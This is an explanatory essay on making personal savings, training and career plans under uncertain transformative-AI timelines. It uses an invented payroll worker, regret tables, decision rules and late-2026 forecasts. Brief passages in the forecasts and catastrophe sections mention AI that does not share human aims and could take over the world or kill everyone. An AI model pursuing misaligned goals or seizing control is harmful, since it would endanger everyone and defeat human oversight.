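# Robust and Regret-Minimizing Personal Plans under Uncertain AI Timelines

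## The two mistakes a personal plan can make about AI

People make plans about money, training and family that run for decades and depend on a guess about what paid work will be like later. Artificial intelligence has made that guess much harder. Some informed people expect AI to replace a large share of human work within a few years, others expect that to take several decades, and some doubt it will happen at all. Planning under uncertain AI timelines means choosing sensibly before anyone knows who is right. Most of the tools for it come from decision theory and policy analysis, which have long dealt with choices whose outcomes nobody can forecast well.

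### Transformative AI and timelines

Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written in 2016 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, as roughly AI that brings about a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that definition leaves a lot to judgment, he added more specific tests. AI would probably qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition, or if AI-based surveillance or weapons drove one directly. It would also qualify if it could perform, unaided and at about the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.

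For someone planning a working life, the test about jobs and wages matters most. By that test, AI is transformative if it changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for example by making much human work replaceable. *Introduction to "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, which opens the papers of a September 2025 conference at Stanford, similarly describes a move from an economy where human intelligence is the bottleneck to one where intelligence is abundant and easy to reproduce.

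The edges of the concept are blurry. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) answers with an analogy: hikers climbing into a cloud can't name the step at which they enter it, but they were still right to plan for poor visibility.

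Karnofsky's jobs test concerns what AI systems can do, but employers may take a long time to use them. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord compares a newly built superintelligent system to a brilliant graduate who still has to apply for entry-level jobs. He guesses that the system might need six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. A worker could therefore keep her job for years after transformative AI becomes possible. She could also lose it well before then, because software could replace her without being able to do everyone else's work.

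A timeline is a person's estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. It is best expressed as a spread of probabilities over years. Ord's has its midpoint at 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. He argues for wide spreads because well-informed people keep disagreeing, and anyone with a narrow range has to assume that the others see less clearly. Giving a single year also misleads listeners, because most people hear it as a promise and complain once it has passed.

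### How one person can go wrong in two directions

Ruth, an invented example, is 36 and runs payroll at a mid-sized firm. She pays into a retirement account every month and is thinking about an accountancy qualification that would take three years of evening study. She has a seven-year-old son and covers part of her mother's rent.

Suppose Ruth becomes convinced that AI will do nearly all office work by 2030. Saving for old age and getting the qualification now seem pointless to her, so she drops both and spends the money on travel with her son. But AI comes late, and at 50 she is still running payroll, earns less than she could have, and has missed fourteen years of contributions.

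Or suppose she dismisses the talk about AI. She enrols, raises her retirement contributions until she has hardly any spare cash, and takes on a mortgage sized to an accountant's salary. Then AI comes early. Her wages stop before she finishes the course, the qualification no longer leads to a job, and nearly all her money is in an account she can't draw on until she is 60.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, thinks that few of the people who worry about AI respond in proportion to what they believe. Many shut the information away and live as if they had never heard it, while others dramatically overreact. As a precedent for acting on an early end, he cites the nuclear war planners at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, who did not pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. Mowshowitz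 adds that this was perhaps not so crazy, given how close some Cold War crises came to nuclear war. Even if the planners judged the danger reasonably, they may have ended up short of money.

Mowshowitz thinks ignoring AI is far from the worst response, since it at least keeps a person from ruining her finances and missing out on life. But he writes mainly for readers who fear that AI will kill everyone, and in that future a cash reserve is useless. His ranking applies poorly to a future in which Ruth is alive and out of work with a mortgage payment due. He grants that in some changed worlds it would be very important to start with capital. Which mistake is worse for a particular person depends on her savings, her debts and how AI's early arrival turns out.

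### Deep uncertainty

Ruth insures her house without knowing whether it will burn down. That works because insurers have records of millions of houses and know roughly how often they burn. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight kept the word "risk" for cases like this one, where somebody can calculate the odds. Nobody can calculate the odds for AI this way, because there are no records of other civilisations inventing it.

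Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy, use the term deep uncertainty for the harder case. It exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of the following:

- **The model**, meaning how the driving forces fit together. Some forecasters extend trends in AI performance. Ord replies that even a perfect extrapolation of the length of task that AI can complete would not settle the date, because nobody knows what length corresponds to human-level ability.
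- **The probabilities** to put into the model.
- **The value of the outcomes.** Ruth may not know how she would weigh ten easy years with her son against a poor old age.

Ruth still knows some things under deep uncertainty. Lempert and colleagues count a future as plausible if no currently available information refutes it, and that test rules out a good deal. Nor does deep uncertainty make every belief equally good. Ord warns government ministers against treating "we don't know" as permission to pick whichever credible timeline suits them, and an individual can be tempted to do the same. If Ruth would rather skip evening classes, for example, a short timeline is convenient. Waiting for the experts to settle the matter doesn't help either, since Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are upon us.

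### From best bets to robust plans

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty was developed in the 1940s and 1950s. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied gambles with known odds, such as those in a casino (Binmore, 2017, *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*). They showed that a person with consistent preferences among such gambles will choose as though maximising the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities, where an outcome's utility is a number for how much she values it. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to cases more like a horse race, where no objective odds exist and each bettor supplies her own. *Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) interprets Savage as arguing that people *ought* to choose this way, and objects that the argument depends on assumptions that experiments have refuted.

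If Savage's method fitted her case, Ruth could write down a probability for each arrival date, score each plan under each date, and pick the plan with the highest probability-weighted average. The weak point is the probabilities, because Savage's axioms require her bets to be consistent with one another but not accurate. Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, notes that a roulette player who feels lucky can satisfy them all. Savage himself called it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside a small world, one where the decision-maker can work through every piece of news she might receive before any of it arrives. Binmore repeats Savage's explanation that in a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large one you have to cross some bridges when you come to them. Ruth can't list today everything she might learn about AI by 2035, so hers is a large world.

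Robust decision making, the alternative most relevant to her problem, came out of RAND in the early 1990s. Lempert and Popper recall that it grew out of their separate work on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to markets, and out of work by their colleague Steve Bankes, a computer scientist, on how imperfect computer models could inform decisions about the next war instead of the last one. In the older practice, which Lempert and colleagues label "predict-then-act", analysts start with a forecast and find the best policy for it. In robust decision making, they start with a candidate policy and use a computer to search for plausible futures in which it fails. They then revise the policy and repeat the search.

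The aim of the search is a robust plan, one that does acceptably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, even if it is best in none of them. Engineers have long designed bridges this way, to withstand many kinds of weather and earthquakes. Lempert and colleagues concede that analysts rarely find a plan that does well in every plausible future. Robust plans also tend to be adaptive, with changes of course decided in advance. When the RAND team applied the method to global sustainable development, no fixed strategy was robust across the futures they tested, so they turned to conditional strategies, including a "safety valve". *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes a safety valve for climate policy as a built-in mechanism that lets emissions cuts go ahead but keeps them from becoming too expensive.

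Ord wants planners to reason from a broad probability distribution, but Lempert and colleagues at RAND say there is no way to know the likelihood of the events that will shape the long term, and that rival parties tend to choose whatever probabilities favour the policy they already wanted. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the RAND method does allow probabilities late in an analysis, provided somebody asks how different they would have to be to reverse the conclusion. Robustness also doesn't suit everyone. An entrepreneur who would consider an ordinary life a failure may care only about the few futures with a huge payoff.

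### Regret as a measured loss

To compare plans across futures, Lempert and colleagues borrow a measure from Savage called regret. It is the gap between what a plan yields in a given future and what the best available plan would have yielded in that same future:

Regret of plan *j* in future *f* = (highest performance of any available plan in *f*) − (performance of *j* in *f*)

Ruth's example uses invented figures to show the arithmetic. Performance is the number of months of living costs she can pay from money she can access on the day her wages stop, whether she has retired or software has taken over payroll.

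| Plan | Late AI: months covered | Late AI: regret | Early AI: months covered | Early AI: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop saving and training | 30 | 210 | 1 | 11 |
| Ordinary career, savings out of reach until 60 | 240 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Ordinary career, some savings within reach | 210 | 30 | 12 | 0 |

The ordinary career with savings out of reach has a regret of 10 months if AI comes early. Keeping some money within reach has a regret of 30 months if AI comes late, which is three times as large. But losing 10 months out of a possible 12 could mean losing the house, while losing 30 out of 240 means somewhat less money in retirement. For cases like this, the RAND researchers also use relative regret, which divides the regret by the best result attainable in that future. By this measure, the ordinary career has the larger regret, at 83% compared with 12.5%.

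The choice of measure also matters. Measuring outcomes in months of living costs leaves out the travel Ruth enjoyed in the plan where she stopped saving. Counting it would make that plan look better, especially if AI came early. This is why Lempert and colleagues test strategies against several measures of value.

Regret can be zero even in a terrible future. If every plan open to Ruth ends equally badly, none of them has any regret in that future, so it gives her no reason to prefer one plan to another. Futures in which AI kills everyone are close to this, except that some plans would let her enjoy more of her life beforehand.

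Regret in this sense is a calculated difference, which can be far from how much regret a person feels. Ruth might never notice the salary she lost by skipping a qualification, yet feel sick for years about a wasted course fee. The measure also compares each plan with the best choice under perfect foresight, so almost any sensible plan will show some regret in some future.

Ord gives the example of writing a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five. In that case he would regret the project, but overall it keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. In the interview, he lists choosing a plan that minimises regret, instead of one that maximises impact, among the common errors people make about timelines. He argues that feeling like a "chump" afterwards doesn't show that the decision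 was wrong in expectation. That is a fair objection to choosing a plan out of fear of regret. It is a weaker objection to measuring losses, which even someone who cares only about averages needs to do.

### Planning for one life

Ord prefers a portfolio in which some people work on what matters if AI comes next year and others on what matters if it comes after 2040, so that no individual has to hedge against everything. This makes sense for a goal that many people share, because anyone's success counts for all of them. But Ruth can't pay her rent with other people's savings, so for her own security she has to do the hedging herself.

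Ruth also gets only one try. A government that runs hundreds of programmes can back those that pay off on average and absorb the failures, but good outcomes in the lives Ruth doesn't live can't make up for a bad one in the life she does. A defender of the standard theory can fairly reply that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result never depended on repetition. If the utilities already reflect how bad it is to run out of money, averaging them is right even for a single choice. This justifies averaging utility but not money, and Ruth still needs a realistic utility for running out of money and a set of probabilities.

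Ord describes a mayor whose town lies near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The mayor should draw up an evacuation plan for the near date and start on earthworks for the far one. A town can often pay for both. A household has a smaller budget, and the money it would keep in cash against an early shock is often the same money it would otherwise invest for retirement.

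Planning is easier for one person in some ways. RAND's analysts look for near-term actions that shape the options of later generations, whereas nothing Ruth does with her savings will change when AI arrives, so she can take the futures as given. She can also change course without a parliament's consent. She doesn't have RAND's computers and their hundreds to millions of scenarios, but Lempert and colleagues accept that people can often reason through deep uncertainty unaided when their intuition about the situation works tolerably well. They cite research finding that mental simulations rarely involve more than three variables or six steps, which leaves room for only a handful of futures. A list that short may omit a scenario that turns out to matter, which harms an analysis more than including an implausible one.

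Ruth's plan also affects her son and her mother. Her son will be in school during particular years regardless of the forecasts, and her mother's rent is due every month. Both would bear part of the loss if Ruth's timeline proved wrong, though neither of them chose it.

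## Turning AI forecasts into scenarios to plan for

Ruth needs a handful of futures to test her plans against, and published forecasts are the obvious source. As of late 2026, their dates range from next year to the next century. Some of that spread is real disagreement, and the rest arises because forecasters use similar words for different events. A date therefore means little unless Ruth knows which event it refers to.

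### Where the forecasts stand in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its dates three times during 2026. The first two revisions concern an "automated coder", AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this event from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. (A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.) One reason was that the length of coding task AI can handle seemed to be doubling about every four months, not every five and a half as the forecasters had previously assumed.

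*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) also gave ranges. Kokotajlo's 80% range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. The late ends of their ranges are forty years apart, even though the two use the same model and much the same evidence.

The November revision was the largest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the authors now think this will probably happen in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

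Their main evidence was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on research at the AI company Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's own contribution had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4% in even their most aggressive model forecast.

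Their November dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, but in the same post they urge companies to pause or slow down, so a slowdown is a real possibility. If Ruth starts from 50%, the middle of their range for white-collar work, and sees a one-in-four chance of a slowdown long enough to push the event past 2027, her own estimate drops to about 38%. The evidence also comes mostly from one company, and a 1.3-fold speed-up would support much less than a threefold one.

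In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Although AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, about 88% of code changes still needed human guidance or contributions, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

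Both statements could be true, because AI may do a large part of the work while progress continues at its old pace if each further gain takes more work than the last. But people can quote whichever statement suits their hopes, October's for late AI or November's for early AI. Picking the convenient forecast is one of the most common errors in this kind of planning. A simple precaution is to write down the whole range of credible dates before working out which ones would give Ruth a reason not to take evening classes.

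Ord made his broad forecast, with a median of 2038, earlier in 2026, before the METR report. His essay for Forethought defines the event as AI that could take over the world if its goals were misaligned with ours, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He defends his broad range partly by pointing out that people regarded as champions of short timelines have broad ranges too. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance of this happening by then. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, and his 80% range extended past 2050.

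Ord divides Kokotajlo's probabilities by American presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. A plan built only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being built for the wrong one. Planning only for the median year has the same problem. If Ruth planned for 2038, Ord's median, she would aim to be ready at 48, but Ord sees about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. She would also have no plan for the half of his forecast that lies beyond 2038.

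### How good past forecasts have been

Forecasters' recent record gives some reason to favor earlier dates for AI capabilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate predictions, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

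Nearly everyone underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

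Todd and most of the other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. So the record supports moving the dates for AI capabilities earlier, but not moving job losses earlier by the same amount. The record also covers only eighteen months, and many of the results come from coding and mathematics tests, so it can't settle whether AI will transform the economy in 2030 or 2050.

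### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what capable AI would do to jobs. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030, then forecast the American economy under each one. An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today, whether or not employers were using it.

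| AI by 2030 | Examples of what it can do | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance coding jobs that take a person a day | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance coding jobs that take five days; driving anywhere people can | 47% | 42% | 41% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, clerical work included | 14% | 13% | 18% |

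The survey's main measure of work was the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The median economist expects it to fall to 61% in 2030 and 58.3% in 2050, partly because the population is ageing. If AI progress is rapid, the forecasts drop to about 59% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. By comparing the rapid and slow forecasts for 2050, Karger and colleagues attribute roughly 10 million lost jobs to AI. That is a large loss, but far from the end of paid work. Even in the rapid case, the median economist expects unemployment of only 6% and a higher real income for the typical household.

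The medians omit the worrying low end of the forecasts. When the researchers pooled the economists' full ranges for 2050 under rapid progress, the result was about a one-in-seven chance of a participation rate below 45%. Multiplying that by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives about a 2% chance of both. Ruth's own risk could be higher than the national figures imply, because most of the economists expected clerical employment to shrink by 2030 whatever the pace of AI.

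Karger and colleagues also separated three sources of spread in the forecasts: how unsure each forecaster is, how far forecasters disagree about which level of AI will arrive, and how far they disagree about what a given level would do. In economists' forecasts of participation in 2050, disagreement about the effects made up about 40% of the total variance, while disagreement about which level would arrive made up 0.2%. Nearly all the rest was individual forecasters' stated uncertainty. An earlier analysis by Cunningham (2025) had concluded the opposite, that people disagree mostly about the AI and not about the economics.

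The survey doesn't fully refute him. Two people who answered for the "rapid" case may have imagined AI systems with different capabilities, and their disagreement about capabilities would then look like one about economics. Every group also rated rapid progress the least likely outcome, so the sample probably included few people with timelines like the AI Futures Project's. The survey also closed months before the November revision. However, Karger and colleagues report that a separate panel gave rapid progress a higher probability in February 2026, and that its economic forecasts were still much the same.

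The finding means that learning the exact date of an AI breakthrough would leave most of Ruth's question unanswered. A third common error is to treat a capability date as a job-loss date. When an AI company no longer needs human researchers, Ruth's employer will still have its old payroll system, contracts and auditors. The economists pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably.

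AI might spread faster than those did. Todd notes that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that the historical figures shown to survey respondents may have pulled their answers towards the past. The delay between capability and job loss is therefore a separate unknown, and Ruth should give it its own range.

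### Why a date is not enough

To decide what to do, Ruth needs more than a reliable date for widespread automation. She also needs to know what will happen to her wages beforehand, what her savings will buy afterwards, and whether anyone will support her.

**Wages.** Pay can rise before it falls. Suppose a payroll run takes ten hours of human work, and software takes over nine of them at almost no cost. One person can now complete ten runs in the time that one used to take. If customers want that many runs at the old price, each of her hours is worth ten times as much. More generally, when software does a share *a* of the work:

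Output per human hour = 1 / (1 − *a*) times the original level

That gives a factor of 2 at 50% automation, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. Once software also does the last 1%, her hour adds nothing the software can't supply, so her wage can't stay above the software's price for the same work. Her pay could therefore peak just before it collapses.

The rise in wages depends on demand. If firms need only as many payroll runs as before, nine out of ten payroll workers become surplus and compete for the remaining jobs, which pushes pay down early. The rise is more plausible across a whole economy, because people who save money on one thing spend it on others. The fall depends on automation being complete, so wages might never collapse if there are always some valuable tasks that machines can't do.

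Economists have not settled how AI will affect jobs and wages. In their review of earlier work, Karger and colleagues note that standard models don't determine whether employment will rise or fall in the short run, partly because automating some tasks often makes others more valuable. In a more extreme 2024 model by the economist Anton Korinek, the economy can grow by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. A pay rise in 2029 would therefore be poor evidence that Ruth's job is safe.

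**Savings.** Economists in the survey expect workers' share of national income to fall from about 55% in 2025 to 45% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and the AI experts expect it to fall to 40%. Owners of capital would receive the rest, so investments could do well while wages do badly. But the economists expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth by then, up from 71% in 2023, and the gains might go mainly to companies in which Ruth holds no shares. Taxes and rising prices could also reduce what her savings can buy.

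One policy in the survey would pay every American adult $1,000 a month and fund it with a 15% tax on all goods and services. If shops passed on the whole tax, savings of $100,000 would buy what about $87,000 bought before. The policy would replace part of Ruth's wage but also reduce what her reserve could buy, so she can't assess the two separately. The $12,000 a year wouldn't replace much of her wage either, since the typical American household had an income of about $80,600 in 2023.

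The median economist put the chance of the United States adopting such a payment by the end of 2026 below 1%. Many respondents thought rapid AI progress would make support more likely in the long run, and some thought support would become inevitable. Another proposal would pay displaced workers 75% of their old salary for up to 18 months. That might cover Ruth until she found a new job, but if she lost her work for good at 41, the payments would end more than 17 years before she could draw on her retirement account.

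### The four scenarios

Combining three possible periods for the arrival of transformative AI with rising or falling wages, sound or damaged savings, and support or no support would produce 24 scenarios, too many for one person to think through. Ruth needs separate scenarios only where the difference would change what she does, which leaves four.

| Scenario | Transformative AI arrives | Ruth's wages | Ruth's savings | Income support |
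|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early with support | By the end of 2031 | Stop while she is about 41 or younger | Small; new taxes may reduce what they buy | Covers basic costs for most people without work, for as long as they need it |
| Early without support | By the end of 2031 | Stop while she is about 41 or younger | Small, and soon her main resource | Short-lived or absent |
| Gradual | 2032 to 2045 | May rise for years before they fall | Six to 19 more years of contributions; investments may gain | Uncertain, but governments have had time to act |
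| Late | After 2045, or never | Continue for most or all of her career | Must pay for an ordinary old age | Ordinary pensions and benefits |

The early case has two scenarios, which differ in how much support Ruth gets, because she would have had the least time to save and support could decide whether she keeps her home. Support also matters in the gradual case, but by then she would have more money of her own and more warning. The state of her savings doesn't need a separate scenario, because in each of the four she can check whether a plan still works if her investments lose half their value.

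The table omits the scenario in which AI arrives early but leaves payroll work intact. Ruth's career would continue in that case, so her finances would look much as they would if AI arrived late, and a plan that works for late AI should work here too.

The dates refer to when AI has changed the economy, not when a laboratory first demonstrates it. If AI can do all office work in 2027 but employers don't begin to use it widely until 2034, Ruth is in the gradual scenario. The boundaries are conventions, and moving either by a year or two would change little. The end of 2031 falls about two years after she would finish a three-year qualification, which leaves little time for it to pay off. By 2045 she would be 55, with most of her saving years behind her.

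The forecasts give these periods very different probabilities. Ord's figures put about 20% on the early period, at least 30% on the gradual one and the rest on later dates, though the event he forecasts isn't quite the replacement of human work. The economists' answers imply only a few per cent for the early period, because they think rapid progress is unlikely and expect most people to keep working even if it happens. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November figures and expects employers to move quickly could reasonably put more than 50% on the early period. Averaging these numbers would mix different events and hide the disagreement.

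The relative odds of the two early scenarios, with and without support, are even harder to estimate. The survey covered only whether governments would act by the end of 2026, which gives little guidance for 2031.

### Where catastrophe fits

Some people who expect AI soon also expect it to go very badly. Mowshowitz thinks that progress as fast as METR's report suggests would probably kill everyone. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher share human aims. Some economists in the Karger survey also mentioned existential risk, social collapse and war as extreme outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's plain-language summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

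A catastrophe that kills everyone has little effect on the choice between personal plans, however likely it is, because every plan ends the same way. War or social breakdown can affect the choice, because a cash reserve or the freedom to move might still help. Ruth can treat those futures as harsher versions of early AI without support.

The risk of extinction does affect when she should spend her money. Suppose she sees a 10% chance of extinction before she retires. She would almost certainly live to enjoy a trip with her son in 2028, whereas money she saves for old age has at most a 90% chance of being useful to her. That is a reason to bring some pleasures forward, but only a weak reason to stop saving, because in the other 90% of cases she may well grow old and need the money.

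## Choosing a rule for deciding without agreed probabilities

Ruth now has four scenarios, and credible forecasters give the early ones anything from a few per cent to more than half. She can rule out a plan without settling who is right if another plan leaves her at least as well off in all four scenarios and better off in at least one. If she counts only months of living costs, she can rule out the plan to stop saving, because keeping some savings within reach beats it whether AI comes early or late.

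Each remaining plan does better than the others in some scenario, so she needs a rule for weighing a good result in one scenario against a bad one in another. The economist Charles Manski, in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, holds that there is no optimal way to do this, only reasonable ones.

### Five rules and their formulas

In these formulas, u(*plan*, *s*) is how good the plan's outcome is in scenario *s*, p(*s*) is the probability of that scenario, and best(*s*) is the best outcome any available plan achieves in it.

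| Rule | Choose | What the person must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | the plan with the highest sum of p(*s*) × u(*plan*, *s*) | A probability for each scenario |
| Maximin | the plan with the highest minimum of u(*plan*, *s*) | Nothing further |
| Hurwicz's weighted rule | the plan with the highest α × (its best outcome) + (1 − α) × (its worst outcome) | A weight α between 0 and 1 |
| Minimax regret | the plan with the lowest maximum of best(*s*) − u(*plan*, *s*) | Nothing further |
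| Satisficing | any plan with u(*plan*, *s*) ≥ *t* in every scenario | A floor *t* |

Expected value is the weighted average from the standard theory. Anderson and Zachary (2022) point out in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that minimising expected regret leads to the same choice as maximising expected value. The term best(*s*) is the same for every plan, so it can't change how the plans rank.

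Maximin comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) quotes his 1950 statement that it is, in general, reasonable when the decision-maker has no prior probabilities. Leonard Savage found it far too pessimistic. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) describes a man who wonders whether his ladder is defective. A new ladder costs him 1 unit. Using the old one gains him 1 if it is sound and costs him 10 if it isn't. Under maximin he throws the old ladder away, however many tests suggest that it is sound, because the worst case is still a fall. If Ruth followed maximin, no sign that AI was running late would change her plan as long as early arrival remained possible.

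Maximin also goes wrong when one scenario is terrible under every plan. The choice then depends on tiny differences within that scenario, even if the chosen plan does much worse than the alternatives in all the others. Puppe and Schlag (2006) offer a partial solution. They show that if every payoff in some scenarios is lower than every payoff in the rest, a person can ignore the bad scenarios without breaking the axioms usually given for maximin.

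The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951, in short notes for the Cowles Commission, an economics research group (*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) tells the history). His rule scores each plan by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, with weight α on the best. With α at 0 the rule is maximin, and with α at 1 it ranks plans by their best outcome alone. It ignores the outcomes in between, so a plan that yields 0, 9, 9 and 10 in four scenarios gets the same score as one that yields 0, 1, 1 and 10, although the first is clearly better.

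Savage's own fix, also from 1951, was to apply Wald's rule to regret instead of outcomes. The person finds each plan's largest regret across the scenarios and picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Scenarios that are equally bad under every plan then no longer affect the choice.

Anderson and Zachary tested the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, with each cost drawn between 0 and 1. Maximin gave an average cost of 0.343 and minimax regret 0.329. Someone who knew the scenarios were equally likely and minimised expected cost would average 0.325. In this test, minimax regret did almost as well without the probabilities, though equal probabilities favour it.

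Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means looking for an option that is good enough. Ruth sets a minimum, such as never falling behind on the rent, and accepts any plan that meets it in every scenario. Several plans may pass, or none, so a second rule is often needed to make the choice.

### A student's choice between sprinting and investing

A first-year university student who takes short timelines seriously has published a small calculation that shows how much the rules' recommendations can differ. The student can either sprint, by studying machine learning full time and trying to contribute to AI safety as soon as possible, or invest, by staying at university and building foundations. The payoffs are measured in units of social impact.

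| Plan | Short timelines | Medium timelines | Average at even odds | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 48 |
| Invest | 0 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 5 |

Maximin favours the sprint, because its worst payoff is 2 and investing's is 0. Expected value at even odds favours investing by a wide margin. Minimax regret also favours investing, because a sprinter who turns out to have had more time gives up 48 units, while an investor who runs out of time gives up 5. Hurwicz's rule favours investing too, unless α is below about 4%. The result under satisficing depends on the floor, since only the sprint passes with a floor of 1, and neither plan passes in both scenarios with a floor of 10.

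The student also works out how confident a person would have to be before sprinting became the better bet. If *p* is the probability of short timelines, the two plans tie when

5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 50(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 48/53, or about 91%. The student thinks that anybody so sure of something so uncertain should be worried.

But that 91% depends almost entirely on the 50, a number the student admits making up. If investing yielded 10 under medium timelines, the sprint would need only 62% confidence. If it yielded 6, the sprint would win both at even odds and under minimax regret. No source could supply the right number. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* disputes the common claim that work counts for more if AI comes soon, concluding that this depends on the problem and on the resources a person brings to it.

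Expected value at even odds and minimax regret switch from one plan to the other at the same payoff here, 7. With two plans and two scenarios, a plan's largest regret is the other plan's advantage in the scenario where that other plan does better, so minimax regret picks the plan with the bigger advantage, as does averaging at 50–50. A person who uses minimax regret in such a choice is therefore acting as if AI were as likely to come early as late, even if she believes she has avoided probabilities. With more plans, the two rules can pick different ones. Anderson and Zachary give a case with three plans and three scenarios where no set of probabilities would give the minimax regret choice the highest expected value.

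The example also applies poorly to Ruth because it measures outcomes in social impact. Having no impact would be merely disappointing for the student, but Ruth can't pay the rent if her accounts are at zero.

### The probability at which preparing pays

Many of Ruth's choices are about whether to take a particular precaution against early AI. Let *C* be her loss from preparing needlessly if AI comes late, and let *L* be how much worse off she is if AI comes early and she hasn't prepared than if she had. Let *p* be the probability that AI comes early.

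If she prepares, her expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If she doesn't, it is *p* × *L*. Preparing is better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

**Prepare when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)**

When the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 20% when being unprepared is four times as bad as preparing for nothing, and to 10% when it is nine times as bad. The student's 91% comes from the same formula, with sprinting as the precaution, *C* = 48 and *L* = 5.

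To use this, Ruth only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not forecast it exactly. If the threshold for a precaution is 10%, Ord (about 20%) and someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November figures (more than 50%) would both tell her to take it, even if they disagreed about everything else. Someone who accepts the economists' estimate of a few per cent would advise against it.

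*L* should include only harm that the precaution would prevent. If early AI arrives with generous income support, a cash reserve may prevent very little harm to Ruth. For the reserve, *p* is therefore the probability of early AI without such support, which is lower than the probability of early AI.

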